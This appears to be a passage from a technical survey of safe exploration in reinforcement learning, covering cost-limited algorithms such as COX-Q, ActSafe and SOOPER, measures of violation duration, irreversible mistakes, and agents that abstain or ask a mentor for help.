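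Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. Each method had six runs of 10 million steps, with a cost limit of 25. The critic's error came close to zero. MICE exceeded the cost limit less than the other methods in the navigation tasks and, according to the researchers, not at all in the running tasks. It was about as safe as two methods designed for zero violations and earned more reward. They report training costs only as curves of average cost, so there is no total to compare with the theoretical bounds.

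It matters where the extra cost is applied. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 in every state, rewards fell, and the agent broke the limit more often with a constant of 5 than with 3. A constant cost doesn't help the agent learn which states to avoid. More pessimism therefore does not necessarily reduce violations, at least when a neural network has to learn from it.

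### How long a violation lasts

Most of these experiments report the average cost per episode, which ignores how violations are spread out. In an example from Eckel and colleagues, two paths past a forbidden zone have similar total costs, but one stays in the zone for eight steps in a row and the other for at most three. They consider the longer stay more harmful, and also less informative because an agent learns more about where the boundary is by crossing it briefly.

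Their measure is the expected maximum of consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they divide the length of the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the length of the episode. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes, then average over the worst batches in each third of training. A value of 0.5 in a 50-step episode means 25 costly steps in a row.

In the hardest version of the Circle2D test task, the agent has to get as close as possible to the centre of a circular forbidden zone without entering it. Two of the algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, each incurred a cost in 11% of training steps, but they differed on the other measures.

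| | CPO | WCSAC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training steps with a cost | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EMCC, first third of training | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| EMCC, last third | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Cost per episode after training (limit 5) | 8.28 | 0.01 |

CPO and WCSAC had equal total cost. CPO explored more safely as measured by EMCC, with about 10 consecutive costly steps in the last third of training against 25 for WCSAC. But WCSAC's final policy had a clearly lower cost, and CPO's exceeded the limit. The EMCC result is more convincing because CPO's batches had ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and the maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher, which put CPO at a disadvantage. However, each figure is an average over only three runs.

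EMCC can also reverse the ranking of two algorithms. In the SafetyPointCircle navigation task, SAC-Lag incurred a cost in 33% of its training steps and TRPO-Lag in 17%. In the last third of training, however, SAC-Lag's EMCC was 0.21 and TRPO-Lag's was 0.58. SAC-Lag broke the limit more often, but for shorter periods at a time.

A low EMCC can be misleading. TRPO-Lag had the lowest values in the later stages of three Circle2D tasks because it had stopped avoiding the forbidden zone and took the shortest route through it. It consistently spent about nine steps per episode in the zone, nearly twice the limit. EMCC is therefore useful only alongside the total cost. The length of a violation matters most when harm builds up over time, as when a motor overheats, and makes no difference when a single step can destroy the robot.

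## Directed exploration within a cost limit

A penalty on cost affects both how much risk an agent accepts and how much it explores. In HASARD, the agents that faced the heaviest penalties became safer largely by giving up exploration. Newer methods control the two separately. One mechanism steers the agent towards actions that might earn more reward or teach it something, and another limits the cost of trying them. DOPE already combines optimism about reward with pessimism about cost, but it has to count visits to each state. The methods below work for continuous motion, and some work with camera images.

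### COX-Q: a limited push towards reward

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an off-policy algorithm. Off-policy agents keep learning from stored experience, so they need fewer steps in the environment. But the policy that collects the data can differ from the policy being trained, so limiting the trained policy's cost doesn't automatically limit the cost of collecting data.

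For each state, the trained policy gives an average action, such as a throttle setting and a steering angle, and adds random noise. COX-Q shifts this average before the agent acts.

1. It estimates the future reward and cost of the average action with several networks. The reward estimate is optimistic: the networks' average plus a multiple of their disagreement.
2. It chooses a direction for the shift. If the predicted cost is within the limit, this is the direction in which the optimistic reward rises fastest. If the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q weighs reward against cost with a Lagrange multiplier, then removes any part of the shift that would raise the cost or lower the reward.
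3. It chooses a distance. A shift that lowers the predicted cost can go the full permitted distance. A shift that raises it has to stop where the predicted cost reaches the limit, and doesn't happen at all if the cost is already over.
4. It adjusts the permitted distance over time, reducing it when the average cost of recent data is too high.

For example, suppose a car is over its cost limit. A unit of throttle would add 2 to the reward and 1 to the cost, and a unit of steering would add 1 to the reward and nothing to the cost. With a multiplier of 1, the combined direction is equal parts throttle and steering. This would still raise the cost, so COX-Q drops the throttle and keeps the steering.

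How far the agent can shift its action depends on how much of the cost limit is left. COX-Q converts the limit for an episode into a limit on discounted future cost, so a limit of 10 per 400-step episode becomes about 1. If the predicted cost is 0.7 and each unit of shift adds 0.2, the agent can shift its action by up to 1.5 units before reaching the limit.

This calculation uses the average cost estimate, not the highest or lowest plausible cost, so COX-Q is neither conservative nor bold in the strict sense. An action whose estimated cost equals the limit will exceed it if the estimate is too low.

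COX-Q therefore also tries to correct the underestimation that affects safety critics. Each of its five cost critics predicts a distribution of future costs as 25 or 32 quantiles. COX-Q pools these predictions, drops some of the lowest and learns from the rest. If the pooled predictions were 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, dropping the lowest would raise their average from 2 to 2.5. In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, dropping predictions can slow learning, so COX-Q keeps them all and trains the policy on a pessimistic estimate based on the upper half of the distribution.

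### What the push costs during training

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q on four walking robots with a speed limit, five navigation tasks and three driving scenarios. They compared it with on-policy algorithms, which learn only from the current policy's data, and with other off-policy algorithms. The walking and navigation results come from ten runs per method.

On the walking robots, COX-Q learned from fewer steps than the on-policy algorithms. Its training cost stayed near or below the limit, especially in the middle and late stages, while the other methods had higher training costs on at least one robot. The main text gives the limit as 5 costly steps per 1,000-step episode, but the appendix gives it as 25. In navigation, COX-Q earned at least as much reward as the other off-policy methods, and its costs ended below the limit. Early in training, however, COX-Q exceeded the limit because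 its critics underestimated the cost. Li and colleagues acknowledge that COX-Q can't control the cost of exploration while its estimates are poor.

The driving scenarios were overtaking, crossing an intersection and turning at a T-junction. The cost limit was close to zero, so the agent counted as over the limit throughout training and could shift its actions only in ways it predicted would not raise the cost. The table adds up results from the three scenarios, with one training run per method in each. Unsafe events are collisions and driving off the road, counted after the first 5,120 of 512,000 steps.

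| Method | Unsafe events in training | Collisions in 6,000 test drives | Test drives that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID (on-policy, improved multiplier) | 14,179 | 709 | 0 |
| SACLag (off-policy, multiplier) | 5,290 | 282 | 2 |
| CAL (conservative cost estimates) | 3,958 | 245 | 19 |
| ORAC (optimistic exploration, no limit on training cost) | 10,641 | 143 | 985 |
| COX-Q | 4,582 | 132 | 5 |

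The comparison with ORAC is the most informative about exploration because Li and colleagues gave ORAC the same kind of critics as COX-Q. Limiting the exploratory push reduced unsafe events during training by 57%, and the final policy was no worse.

CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training, 624 fewer than COX-Q. But COX-Q had 115 fewer collisions and off-road accidents in the 6,000 test drives, so at those rates COX-Q's total would fall below CAL's after about 33,000 drives. This applies the earlier break-even calculation to real data, but the figure is very uncertain because each scenario had only one run. CAL also uses different critics, so its higher accident rate after training may have nothing to do with how it explored.

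To separate the effects of the critics and the push, Li and colleagues ran the new critics on two walking and two navigation tasks with no push, with ORAC's unlimited push and with COX-Q's limited one. All three versions earned more reward than the other algorithms, so most of the improvement came from the critics. On the walking robots, both kinds of push raised the training cost, but only the limited push kept it within the limit. In navigation, the three versions performed about equally. Reward and cost pulled the action in conflicting directions in less than 10% of early steps there, so the two pushes were usually almost the same. The main obstacle was underestimated cost, which a better exploration rule doesn't fix.

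### ActSafe: learning what is safe before seeking reward

An agent that explores only where it expects reward may never find out how much of its environment is safe. Suppose a robot knows two safe routes. The first earns 5 points. The second earns 2 and runs along the edge of the area the robot knows to be safe. If the robot always takes the 5-point route, it will never learn that a route just beyond the edge is also safe and earns 9.

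*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) divides learning into two stages. In the first, the agent ignores the task's reward. It considers only policies whose expected cost is within the limit under every plausible model of the environment, and runs the one whose outcome it is least certain about. This improves the model, so similar policies can then qualify as safe. In the second stage, the agent looks for the highest reward while still staying within the limit under every plausible model.

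ActSafe must start with a known set of safe policies. If the environment changes smoothly and a few technical conditions hold, every episode's expected cost is within the limit with high probability. After a finite number of episodes, ActSafe also finds a policy within ε of the best one it can reach by expanding the safe set. The theoretical number of episodes is large, and it grows by a factor of at least 4 when ε is halved and at least 64 when the episode length is doubled.

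In tests with a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe explored for ten episodes without incurring any cost. A version that used only the average model broke the limits, as did OPAX, an algorithm that seeks information without regard to safety. Despite staying within the limits, ActSafe covered the range of possible motions well, as OPAX did, but it ended up with somewhat less reward.

For tasks with camera images, ActSafe uses an ensemble of neural networks. Untrained networks can't predict danger, so As and colleagues gave every method 200,000 warm-up steps (about 200 episodes, or 4% of training) in which safety was disregarded. They compare this to collecting data under supervision. After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than the other methods. But this procedure is bold exploration followed by conservative exploration, so the result doesn't show that ActSafe can explore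 safely from the start without prior data.

In three navigation tasks where reward came only near the goal, ActSafe earned much more reward than a greedy version that sought reward from the start, and it broke the cost limit only once, in one task. In a cart-pole test, an agent that explored with random, unsafe actions learned a worse model than ActSafe despite taking more risk, because random actions rarely lead to informative situations.

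*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the two-stage design. Its algorithm first visits states from which it can extend the known safe area, starting with those whose safety is most uncertain. Once the remaining uncertainty is small enough, it seeks reward inside that area.

### SOOPER: exploring until the prior policy has to take over

During ActSafe's first stage, the agent can collect very little reward and may learn about things that don't matter for the task. SOOPER, Wendl and colleagues' algorithm, seeks reward and information at the same time. It starts with a prior policy that is safe but not very good, which can come from a simulator or old data. The prior serves the same purpose as the safe baseline in DOPE, but SOOPER can switch to it mid-episode.

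Before each action, the agent checks whether it could still finish the episode safely by handing over to the prior afterwards. It takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ only if

$$\sum_{i<t}\gamma^i c_i+\gamma^t Q(s_t,a_t)<d .$$

The sum is the discounted cost so far in this episode, and $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the prior. If their total reaches the limit $d$, the agent uses the prior's action instead and repeats the check at the next step.

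Suppose the limit is 5, the agent has already incurred a cost of 2, and there is no discounting. The agent can take an action whose remaining cost is pessimistically estimated at 2.5, but not one estimated at 3.5. Because the check uses the actual cost so far, a low-cost start to an episode leaves more room for exploration later.

SOOPER estimates the cost with a world model, an ensemble of networks that predict the next state, reward and cost. At every step, it adds a penalty to this estimate in proportion to how much the networks disagree, so the penalty is largest where the model is least reliable.

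The agent practices mostly inside the world model, where accidents do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the prior would have to take over, and the agent then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. If that estimate is 4, a shortcut that appears to be worth 9 but triggers the handover counts as only 4, so the agent prefers a safe shortcut worth 7. SOOPER doesn't need a Lagrange multiplier, and it adds a bonus for uncertain predictions, which encourages the agent to collect data that will improve the model.

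Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost of every training episode is within the limit. The proof assumes that the environment is smooth, that its noise is Gaussian and that the model's error bars contain the true values. It also assumes that, from every state, the prior's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. This last condition is demanding because exploration takes the agent to states that the prior would avoid.

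They also bound the reward lost during training. Over $N$ episodes, the regret is at most of order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N,$$

where Γ measures how much the agent's observations can reveal about the environment. The average loss per episode shrinks towards zero only if Γ grows more slowly than $N^{1/7}$, which is true for very smooth environments. ActSafe has no such bound, because its first stage can earn arbitrarily little.

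### SOOPER in simulation and on a real car

Wendl and colleagues ran SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five runs each. They trained the priors in a simulator that differed from the test environment, for example in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. The comparison methods started from the same priors and included SAILR, an earlier algorithm with a backup policy, and two constrained learners with no safety guarantee during training. SOOPER's highest average cost at any point in training was within the limit on every task. It also matched or beat the reward of every other method that stayed within the limit.

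They then trained it on a remote-controlled car that had to steer around three tyres to reach a goal, making 60 decisions per second. Over five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. It also improved safely on a prior trained from 25,000 recorded steps, which the researchers put at about ten minutes of driving.

Several ablations show what each part contributes.

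- **Exploration bonus.** On the cart-pole, regret was lowest with a moderate bonus. With a smaller one, the agent didn't expand its safe set enough, and with a larger one it spent too long gathering information.
- **Pessimism.** Increasing the charge for disagreement made the agent keep within the limit more reliably. Lower charges gave higher rewards.
- **Ending simulated episodes early.** Without this, the agent got no signal that it was relying on the prior. It continued to incur high costs in two tasks and did not reach the best safe performance.
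- **The prior as a starting point.** In a navigation task with a goal half the original size, agents that learned from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even when they had a safe policy to fall back on. An agent that started from the prior but braked in an emergency was safe, but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

The last result suggests that much of SOOPER's speed comes from starting with a policy that can already roughly do the task. A fallback that only prevents accidents doesn't provide this head start. Similarly, As and colleagues note that safety filters, which replace unsafe actions, can leave an agent with very uninformative data.

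### Sampling-based safe reinforcement learning

ActSafe and SOOPER both need the highest cost under any plausible model, which is usually impossible to calculate exactly, so they approximate it with a heuristic or add a penalty for uncertainty. Vignola and colleagues instead sample random models and require the policy to stay within the cost limit in all of them. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the true one, and the algorithm tightens the limit slightly to allow for the remaining difference.

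The guarantee can require a huge number of models. Suppose a random model has an 8% chance of being close on any one state variable. With two variables, about 470 models are enough for a 95% chance that at least one is close on both. With seven variables, it takes about 143 million. Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian process tests and five in their neural network tests. They acknowledge that the theorems don't cover the neural version.

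The other change replaces the exploration bonus for uncertainty with a second constraint. A bonus has to be scaled to the reward, and a poorly chosen scale leads to too much or too little exploration. Under the constraint, the agent considers only safe policies whose total uncertainty along their path is above a threshold, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. When no safe policy meets the threshold, the agent has little left to learn and stops exploring.

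On the pendulum task, this method found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. The threshold made little difference in the first episode because the highest-reward policy was already informative. When the threshold was set too high, no safe policy could meet it, so exploration stopped too early.

A version that checked the limit using only the average model exceeded it on both the pendulum and the cart-pole, while the full method stayed within it. Results were similar on the real car over 75 episodes and three runs. The full method improved on its prior and stayed within a limit of 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres, while the average-model version had higher costs. The two versions differ only in how they check the limit, so these comparisons isolate the effect of pessimism.

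In five simulated tasks, Vignola and colleagues started SOOPER and their own method from the same offline data. Across 25 runs per task, their method earned more reward than SOOPER and stayed within the cost limit in every episode.

### What each method needs and guarantees

| Method | Needed beforehand | Check before exploring | Guarantee during training | Guarantee on learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
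| COX-Q | no safe policy | average predicted cost | none | none |
| ActSafe | a set of safe policies | cost under every plausible model | every episode within the limit | near-optimal final policy |
| SOOPER | a safe prior policy | cost so far plus pessimistic cost of the prior | every episode within the limit | bounded regret throughout |
| Sampling-based | a model under which some policy is safe with slack | cost under every sampled model | every episode within the limit | near-optimal final policy |

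The guarantees hold with high probability and limit expected cost. They apply to idealised versions of the algorithms, and a neural ensemble may not satisfy their assumptions.

Nobody has compared all four methods on the same tasks. COX-Q can start with the least knowledge, but it violates constraints as it learns. The other three avoid most violations during training because they rely on an existing simulator, a supervised warm-up or previously collected data. Vignola and colleagues allow the offline data to come from an unsafe policy. As with ViGIS, violations during that earlier phase also count unless they happened in a simulator.

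The experiments also help explain when directed exploration is safe. COX-Q's directed exploration raised the training cost on the walking robots, but not above the limit, because the agent allowed itself to incur cost up to that limit. ActSafe could seek out uncertain situations without incurring any cost because it first ruled out every policy that might be unsafe. In both cases, exploration helped a cautious agent find better policies, most clearly in the tasks with rare rewards, but did not itself reduce violations during training.

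### When the prior is unsafe or the model is wrong

A fallback is only as safe as the policy it uses. If the cost limit is 5 but the prior policy's true cost is 6 per episode, SOOPER's check would fail at the first step even with a perfect model, and the agent would hand control to the prior. The agent would exceed the limit in every episode unless it found an action that brought the predicted total cost below 5.

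A model that underestimates cost causes a different failure. Suppose the agent has incurred a cost of 2.5, and the model predicts that the prior can finish the episode for another 2, so the total of 4.5 passes the check. If finishing actually costs 4, the episode ends at 6.5, and the handover comes too late to keep it within the limit.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER by adding random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The priors had trained without this noise, but SOOPER still respected the limits because the priors were conservative enough to leave room for error. It also reached good policies from three priors with different degrees of caution. All these tests began with a safe prior, however, so they don't show how SOOPER would recover from an unsafe one.

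Training an agent inside a model can make the model's errors more dangerous. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) describes how an agent that maximises reward in an imperfect model may find behaviour that works well there but badly in reality. Under the paper's definition, a model is safe only if it never reverses the true ranking of two policies. A model that is accurate on average can still fail this test. For instance, it may wrongly predict that a gap is wide enough to drive through, and the agent is then likely to choose that route.

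SOOPER's uncertainty penalty discourages such routes only if the networks' predictions for them differ, and the networks may all make the same mistake. Li and colleagues identify a similar problem as the main limitation of COX-Q. Its critics learn from pooled predictions, so their estimates may agree even in unfamiliar situations.

An agent can also learn its fallback instead of receiving one. *RECREG* (2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy at the same time. The task policy acts as long as the backup could keep the risk acceptably low from the current state, and otherwise the backup takes over. As the backup improves, the task policy can explore more widely. But early in training, when the agent most needs protection, the backup and the estimates of its risk are both poor, so the agent may allow unsafe actions.

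## When a mistake cannot be undone

Every argument so far for taking risks early assumes that no single violation does more than some fixed amount of harm and that the agent can carry on afterwards. The bold learner in the break-even calculation breaks its limit 400 times in its first 2,000 episodes and makes up for this over the next 42,000. If each violation had a 1% chance of destroying it, it would have about a 2% chance of surviving the first 2,000 episodes.

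### Two actions, one of them possibly fatal

Suppose a robot can take a familiar road that earns 10 points a day or a shortcut that earns 12. If each trip on the shortcut carries a 1% chance of repairable damage that subtracts 50 points, the shortcut earns 11.5 points a day on average, and the robot should use it. If the 1% is instead the chance of an accident that destroys the robot, an accident loses everything the robot would have earned later. With 1,000 days left, that is about 10,000 points, so each trip gains 2 points but loses about 100 on average. The shortcut is the better choice only in roughly the last 20 days.

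At the start, the robot doesn't know how likely an accident is on each trip, and finding out is dangerous. To be 95% confident that the risk is below 1%, it has to complete 299 trips without an accident. If the risk really is 1%, there is a 95% chance that an accident destroys the robot before it finishes, in which case it can't use what it learned.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible worlds. In one, action A earns a point at every step, while action B leads to a state where all later rewards are zero. In the other, A and B are swapped. The agent has no evidence about which world it is in before its first choice, so whatever it does, it loses at least half of the achievable reward on average in one of the two worlds. The zero-reward state is a trap, a state from which the agent can never recover its losses. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues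 (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call the same problem "Heaven or Hell". No learning algorithm can solve it without a further assumption or source of information.

### Is safe exploration just low-regret learning?

Some AI safety researchers think safe exploration needs no separate theory because designing good low-regret learners is enough. They argue that if a catastrophe counts as a large enough loss of reward, an agent with low regret has to avoid catastrophes while still gathering useful information.

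Relying on a regret bound to limit catastrophes is reasonable if regret compares the agent's whole life with the best possible life from the same starting point. Suppose a run of $T$ steps is worth $T$ points and a catastrophe at the start loses all of them. An agent whose expected regret is at most $\sqrt T$ then has at most a $1/\sqrt T$ chance of such a catastrophe, which is 1% for 10,000 steps. That may still be too high, particularly if the accident would also harm people whose losses the reward leaves out.

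But most regret guarantees don't cover this case. As Kosoy explains, they either assume that there are no traps or divide time into episodes. In some episodic theories, the agent returns to the start after each episode, so a fatal mistake ruins one episode at most. In others, the agent stays where it is, and its regret for each episode is the gap between how well it did and the best it could have done from there. An agent that falls into a trap in its first episode has no regret in any later one, because nothing it could do would make a difference. Plaut and colleagues object that such a measure counts an agent in Hell as a success.

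Kosoy adds that algorithms with this kind of guarantee for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. For example, if an agent picks one of four actions at random in 1% of its steps, and one of the four leads over a cliff, it has a 0.25% chance of going over by accident each time it passes the cliff. After 1,000 passes, it has a 92% chance of having fallen.

Low regret is therefore a sensible goal, provided we count regret from the beginning. But the two-world example shows that an agent can't achieve it in general without extra help or knowledge. Most of the work on irreversible mistakes is about what kind of help or knowledge is enough.

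### Agents that have to try everything

Even a much weaker goal than low regret is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that only have to act optimally in the long run, from wherever they have ended up. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, the gap between its expected future reward and the best achievable from its current position shrinks to zero with probability 1. An agent that falls into a trap can still qualify, since every policy does equally badly there.

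The theorem also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal rewards forever, an assumption called "No Heaven". Under these conditions, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or permanently unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call an agent in the second state "incapacitated", because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom of action before it could no longer come to harm.

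The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an agent keeps finding itself on a roof and at some point stops jumping off for good.

1. Imagine a second world that matches the real one exactly until the agent's next jump, which brings maximal reward forever.
2. The agent never makes that jump, so its experience is the same in both worlds and it behaves the same way in both.
3. In the second world, jumping has a value of 1. The agent's own value stays below that by some margin, because of the No Heaven assumption.
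4. The agent is therefore not asymptotically optimal in the second world, which contradicts the guarantee. It has to keep jumping, infinitely often.

If each jump has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving $j$ jumps is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^j$. If ε is 0.1%, that chance is below 1% after 5,000 jumps and approaches zero as the number of jumps grows.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker version for agents whose shortfall only has to vanish on average over time. They add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time explore in this self-destructive way, even in environments that contain a heaven.

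The theorem gives no timescale, so an agent could wait a very long time between jumps. It also depends on the guarantee covering every computable environment, so a designer willing to rule out worlds where jumping off a roof brings eternal reward can build an agent that never jumps. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. By never testing it, he accepted a small chance of missing something wonderful.

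A Bayesian agent, which weighs every possible world by its probability, can make the same choice. In an example from the paper, one action always earns 0.5. Another earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 at every step after that, but there is a 50% chance that it never earns anything. The agent should try the uncertain action at the first step, because doing so has an expected value of about 0.59. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that the action will ever earn anything falls to about 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent should take the certain 0.5 from then on. It may miss a large reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider such behaviour reasonable.

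### Abstaining in unfamiliar situations

An agent without a helper can still refuse to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that already has a policy for its task and has to learn when to use it. In each round, the agent observes a situation $x$, described by $n$ numbers. It can abstain, for a reward of zero, or commit to the policy, for an expected reward that is at most 1 but can be far below zero. It learns only from committing, which gives it a noisy observation of the reward.

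Their model replaces the usual limit on the size of a loss with a limit on how fast rewards change. If two situations are a distance $z$ apart, the rewards for committing in them differ by at most $Lz$. The agent also knows that committing is worthwhile at the origin, which stands for the situations the policy handles well. Distance from the origin therefore measures how unfamiliar a situation is. Situations are drawn independently from a fixed but unknown distribution, whatever the agent does.

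Standard bandit algorithms try every option at least once, and Liaw and Plaut show that this optimism can fail in the first round. Suppose the reward for committing is $1-L\|x\|$, where $\|x\|$ is the distance from the origin, and the distances follow a distribution so spread out that their average is infinite, such as the Cauchy distribution. An agent that always commits in the first round then has infinite expected regret. In the Cauchy case with one dimension and $L=1$, each tenfold increase in the range of distances adds about 1.5 points to the average loss, which grows without limit. The proof adapts easily to agents that commit with some constant probability, or that abstain for a fixed number of rounds before committing.

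In some problems, no algorithm can guarantee low regret, however cautious it is. Suppose every situation in a run of 1,000 rounds is 1,000 units from the origin, with $L=1$. Committing might earn 1 point each time or lose 999 each time. A single attempt in the bad case loses 999 points, while never committing in the good case forgoes 1,000 over the run.

Their algorithm takes these steps.

1. It draws a trusted region around the origin with radius $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, and always abstains outside it.
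2. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length $T^{-1/(n+2)}$.
3. For each cube, it records the average reward from committing there. It adds a margin for noise and another for differences within the cube.
4. It commits unless this highest plausible reward is below zero, in which case it abstains in that cube for good.

Inside the trusted region, the agent follows a bold rule: it keeps committing until the evidence shows that committing does harm. It can do this because the region limits the damage. In a one-dimensional run of 500,000 rounds with $L=1$, the radius is about 13, so no commitment inside the region has an expected loss of more than about 13 points.

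The expected regret is at most of order

$$(L+\sigma^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}\;+\;T\cdot\Pr\big[\|x\|\ge\ln T\big],$$

where σ measures the noise. The first term comes from learning inside the region, and the second from good opportunities that the agent passes up outside it. For any fixed distribution, the average regret per round shrinks to zero, though slowly. Even with $n=1$ and without constants, the first term is smaller than $T$ only after about 25 million rounds. Always abstaining has a regret of at most $T$, so the theorem doesn't show any advantage over doing nothing in shorter runs.

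The algorithm did better than that in small simulations. Liaw and Plaut ran it on one-dimensional situations for up to 500,000 rounds, ten times per setting, and compared it with always committing, always abstaining and Lipschitz UCB1, a standard optimistic algorithm.

| Reward for committing | Distances | Lipschitz UCB1 | Cautious algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 1 | mostly short (Gaussian) | low regret | low regret |
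| always 1 | sometimes huge (Cauchy) | low regret | low regret |
| falls with distance | mostly short (Gaussian) | low regret | low regret |
| falls with distance | sometimes huge (Cauchy) | very high regret | low regret |

Caution mattered only when very unfamiliar situations were both harmful and fairly common. The comparison included no other risk-averse algorithm because none was found that suited the same problem.

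The model represents very large losses better than permanent ones. A loss of 10,000 points ruins a run of 10,000 rounds, but an agent with a million rounds ahead can recover from it, so the trusted region grows with the length of the run. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this and suggest inescapable traps as a better model of permanent failure. The algorithm must also be given $L$ and the noise level in advance. If the designer sets $L$ too low, a mistake inside the trusted region can be much worse than expected.

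The zero-violation algorithms that start from a known safe policy can also fall back on it, but they limit harm by experimenting rarely. If a single experiment can destroy the agent, experimenting rarely only delays its destruction.

### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about dangers from a person who knows them, without having to try anything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) model this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The agent's payoff $\mu_t$ in each round is its probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run is the product of these payoffs. A payoff of 0.999 in every round gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

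The agent never observes its payoffs and can only ask a mentor what to do. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. In ordinary theory, total regret can grow as long as the average per round shrinks, but here the total has to approach zero as runs get longer. The share of rounds in which the agent asks for help should also approach zero.

The agent has to ask before acting in an unfamiliar situation, so it needs some notion of similarity. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalization:

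$$\big|\,\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\,\big|\;\le\;L\,\|x-x'\| ,$$

where $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action in situation $x$. In words, using the advice for a similar situation $x'$ changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two. For instance, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a 3.1 mm spot. If there is a medical threshold at exactly 3 mm, the description has to place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't have to know $L$ or the right description, but it must be able to measure how far a new situation is from the ones it has asked about.

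Similarity alone does not keep the agent safe. Suppose the situations fall into 10,000 narrow sections, each with its own correct action out of two, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time. With $L=1$, each wrong action has on average only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance of survival is roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

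They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The rule "brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" belongs to such a class, while an arbitrary list of 10,000 answers doesn't. One version of the theorem also requires that the situations not be too concentrated on particular points.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers it when the policy's action differs from the mentor's. In each round, the agent uses these weights to choose a policy, which proposes an action. If the mentor has recommended that action in a sufficiently similar situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to keep the weights accurate. The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the similarity check ensures that each wrong action adds little risk.

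The table gives orders of magnitude for a million rounds, without constants and logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of quantities needed to describe a situation.

| $n$ | Questions, $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | Added risk of catastrophe, $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 530,000 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |

The share of rounds in which the agent needs help eventually approaches zero, but when ten quantities describe each situation, it still asks for help in most of the first million rounds. The number of questions grows so quickly because the agent needs examples covering the whole space of situations.

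The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could both avoid catastrophe and do its task well without resets. In a follow-up, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that it can. They define regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned in a separate run from the same start, minus the agent's total reward. An agent that falls into Hell at its first step therefore has a regret of $T-1$. Each time the agent departs from the mentor's advice, it may slightly raise the chance of reaching a bad state, where it can lose at most all the remaining reward. If these increases add up to $R$ over the run, the total loss is at most about $TR$. Their algorithm makes $R$ shrink as $T$ grows, so the average loss per step goes to zero. With $n=1$ and a million steps, the bounds on regret and the number of questions are both on the order of 32,000.

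These guarantees are relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor will be about as reckless. Kosoy makes the stronger assumption that the advisor never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action in every state. The agent takes an action on its own only if the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. It can then approach the best possible performance even if the advisor is mediocre. Ignoring constant factors, for a planning horizon of 10,000 steps, the regret is of order 1,000 and the agent asks for help on the order of 10 times. But the proof covers only a finite number of states and hypotheses, and the constants grow quickly with the number of hypotheses.

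Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, works in a far wider range of environments, but it is only an idealised design. It leaves all exploration to a mentor, and asks for the mentor's help more often when it expects to learn more from watching. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and stops asking. Having the mentor only veto dangerous actions would interfere less, but Cohen and colleagues warn that people avoid some dangerous sequences of actions only because they would never think of them, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed one.

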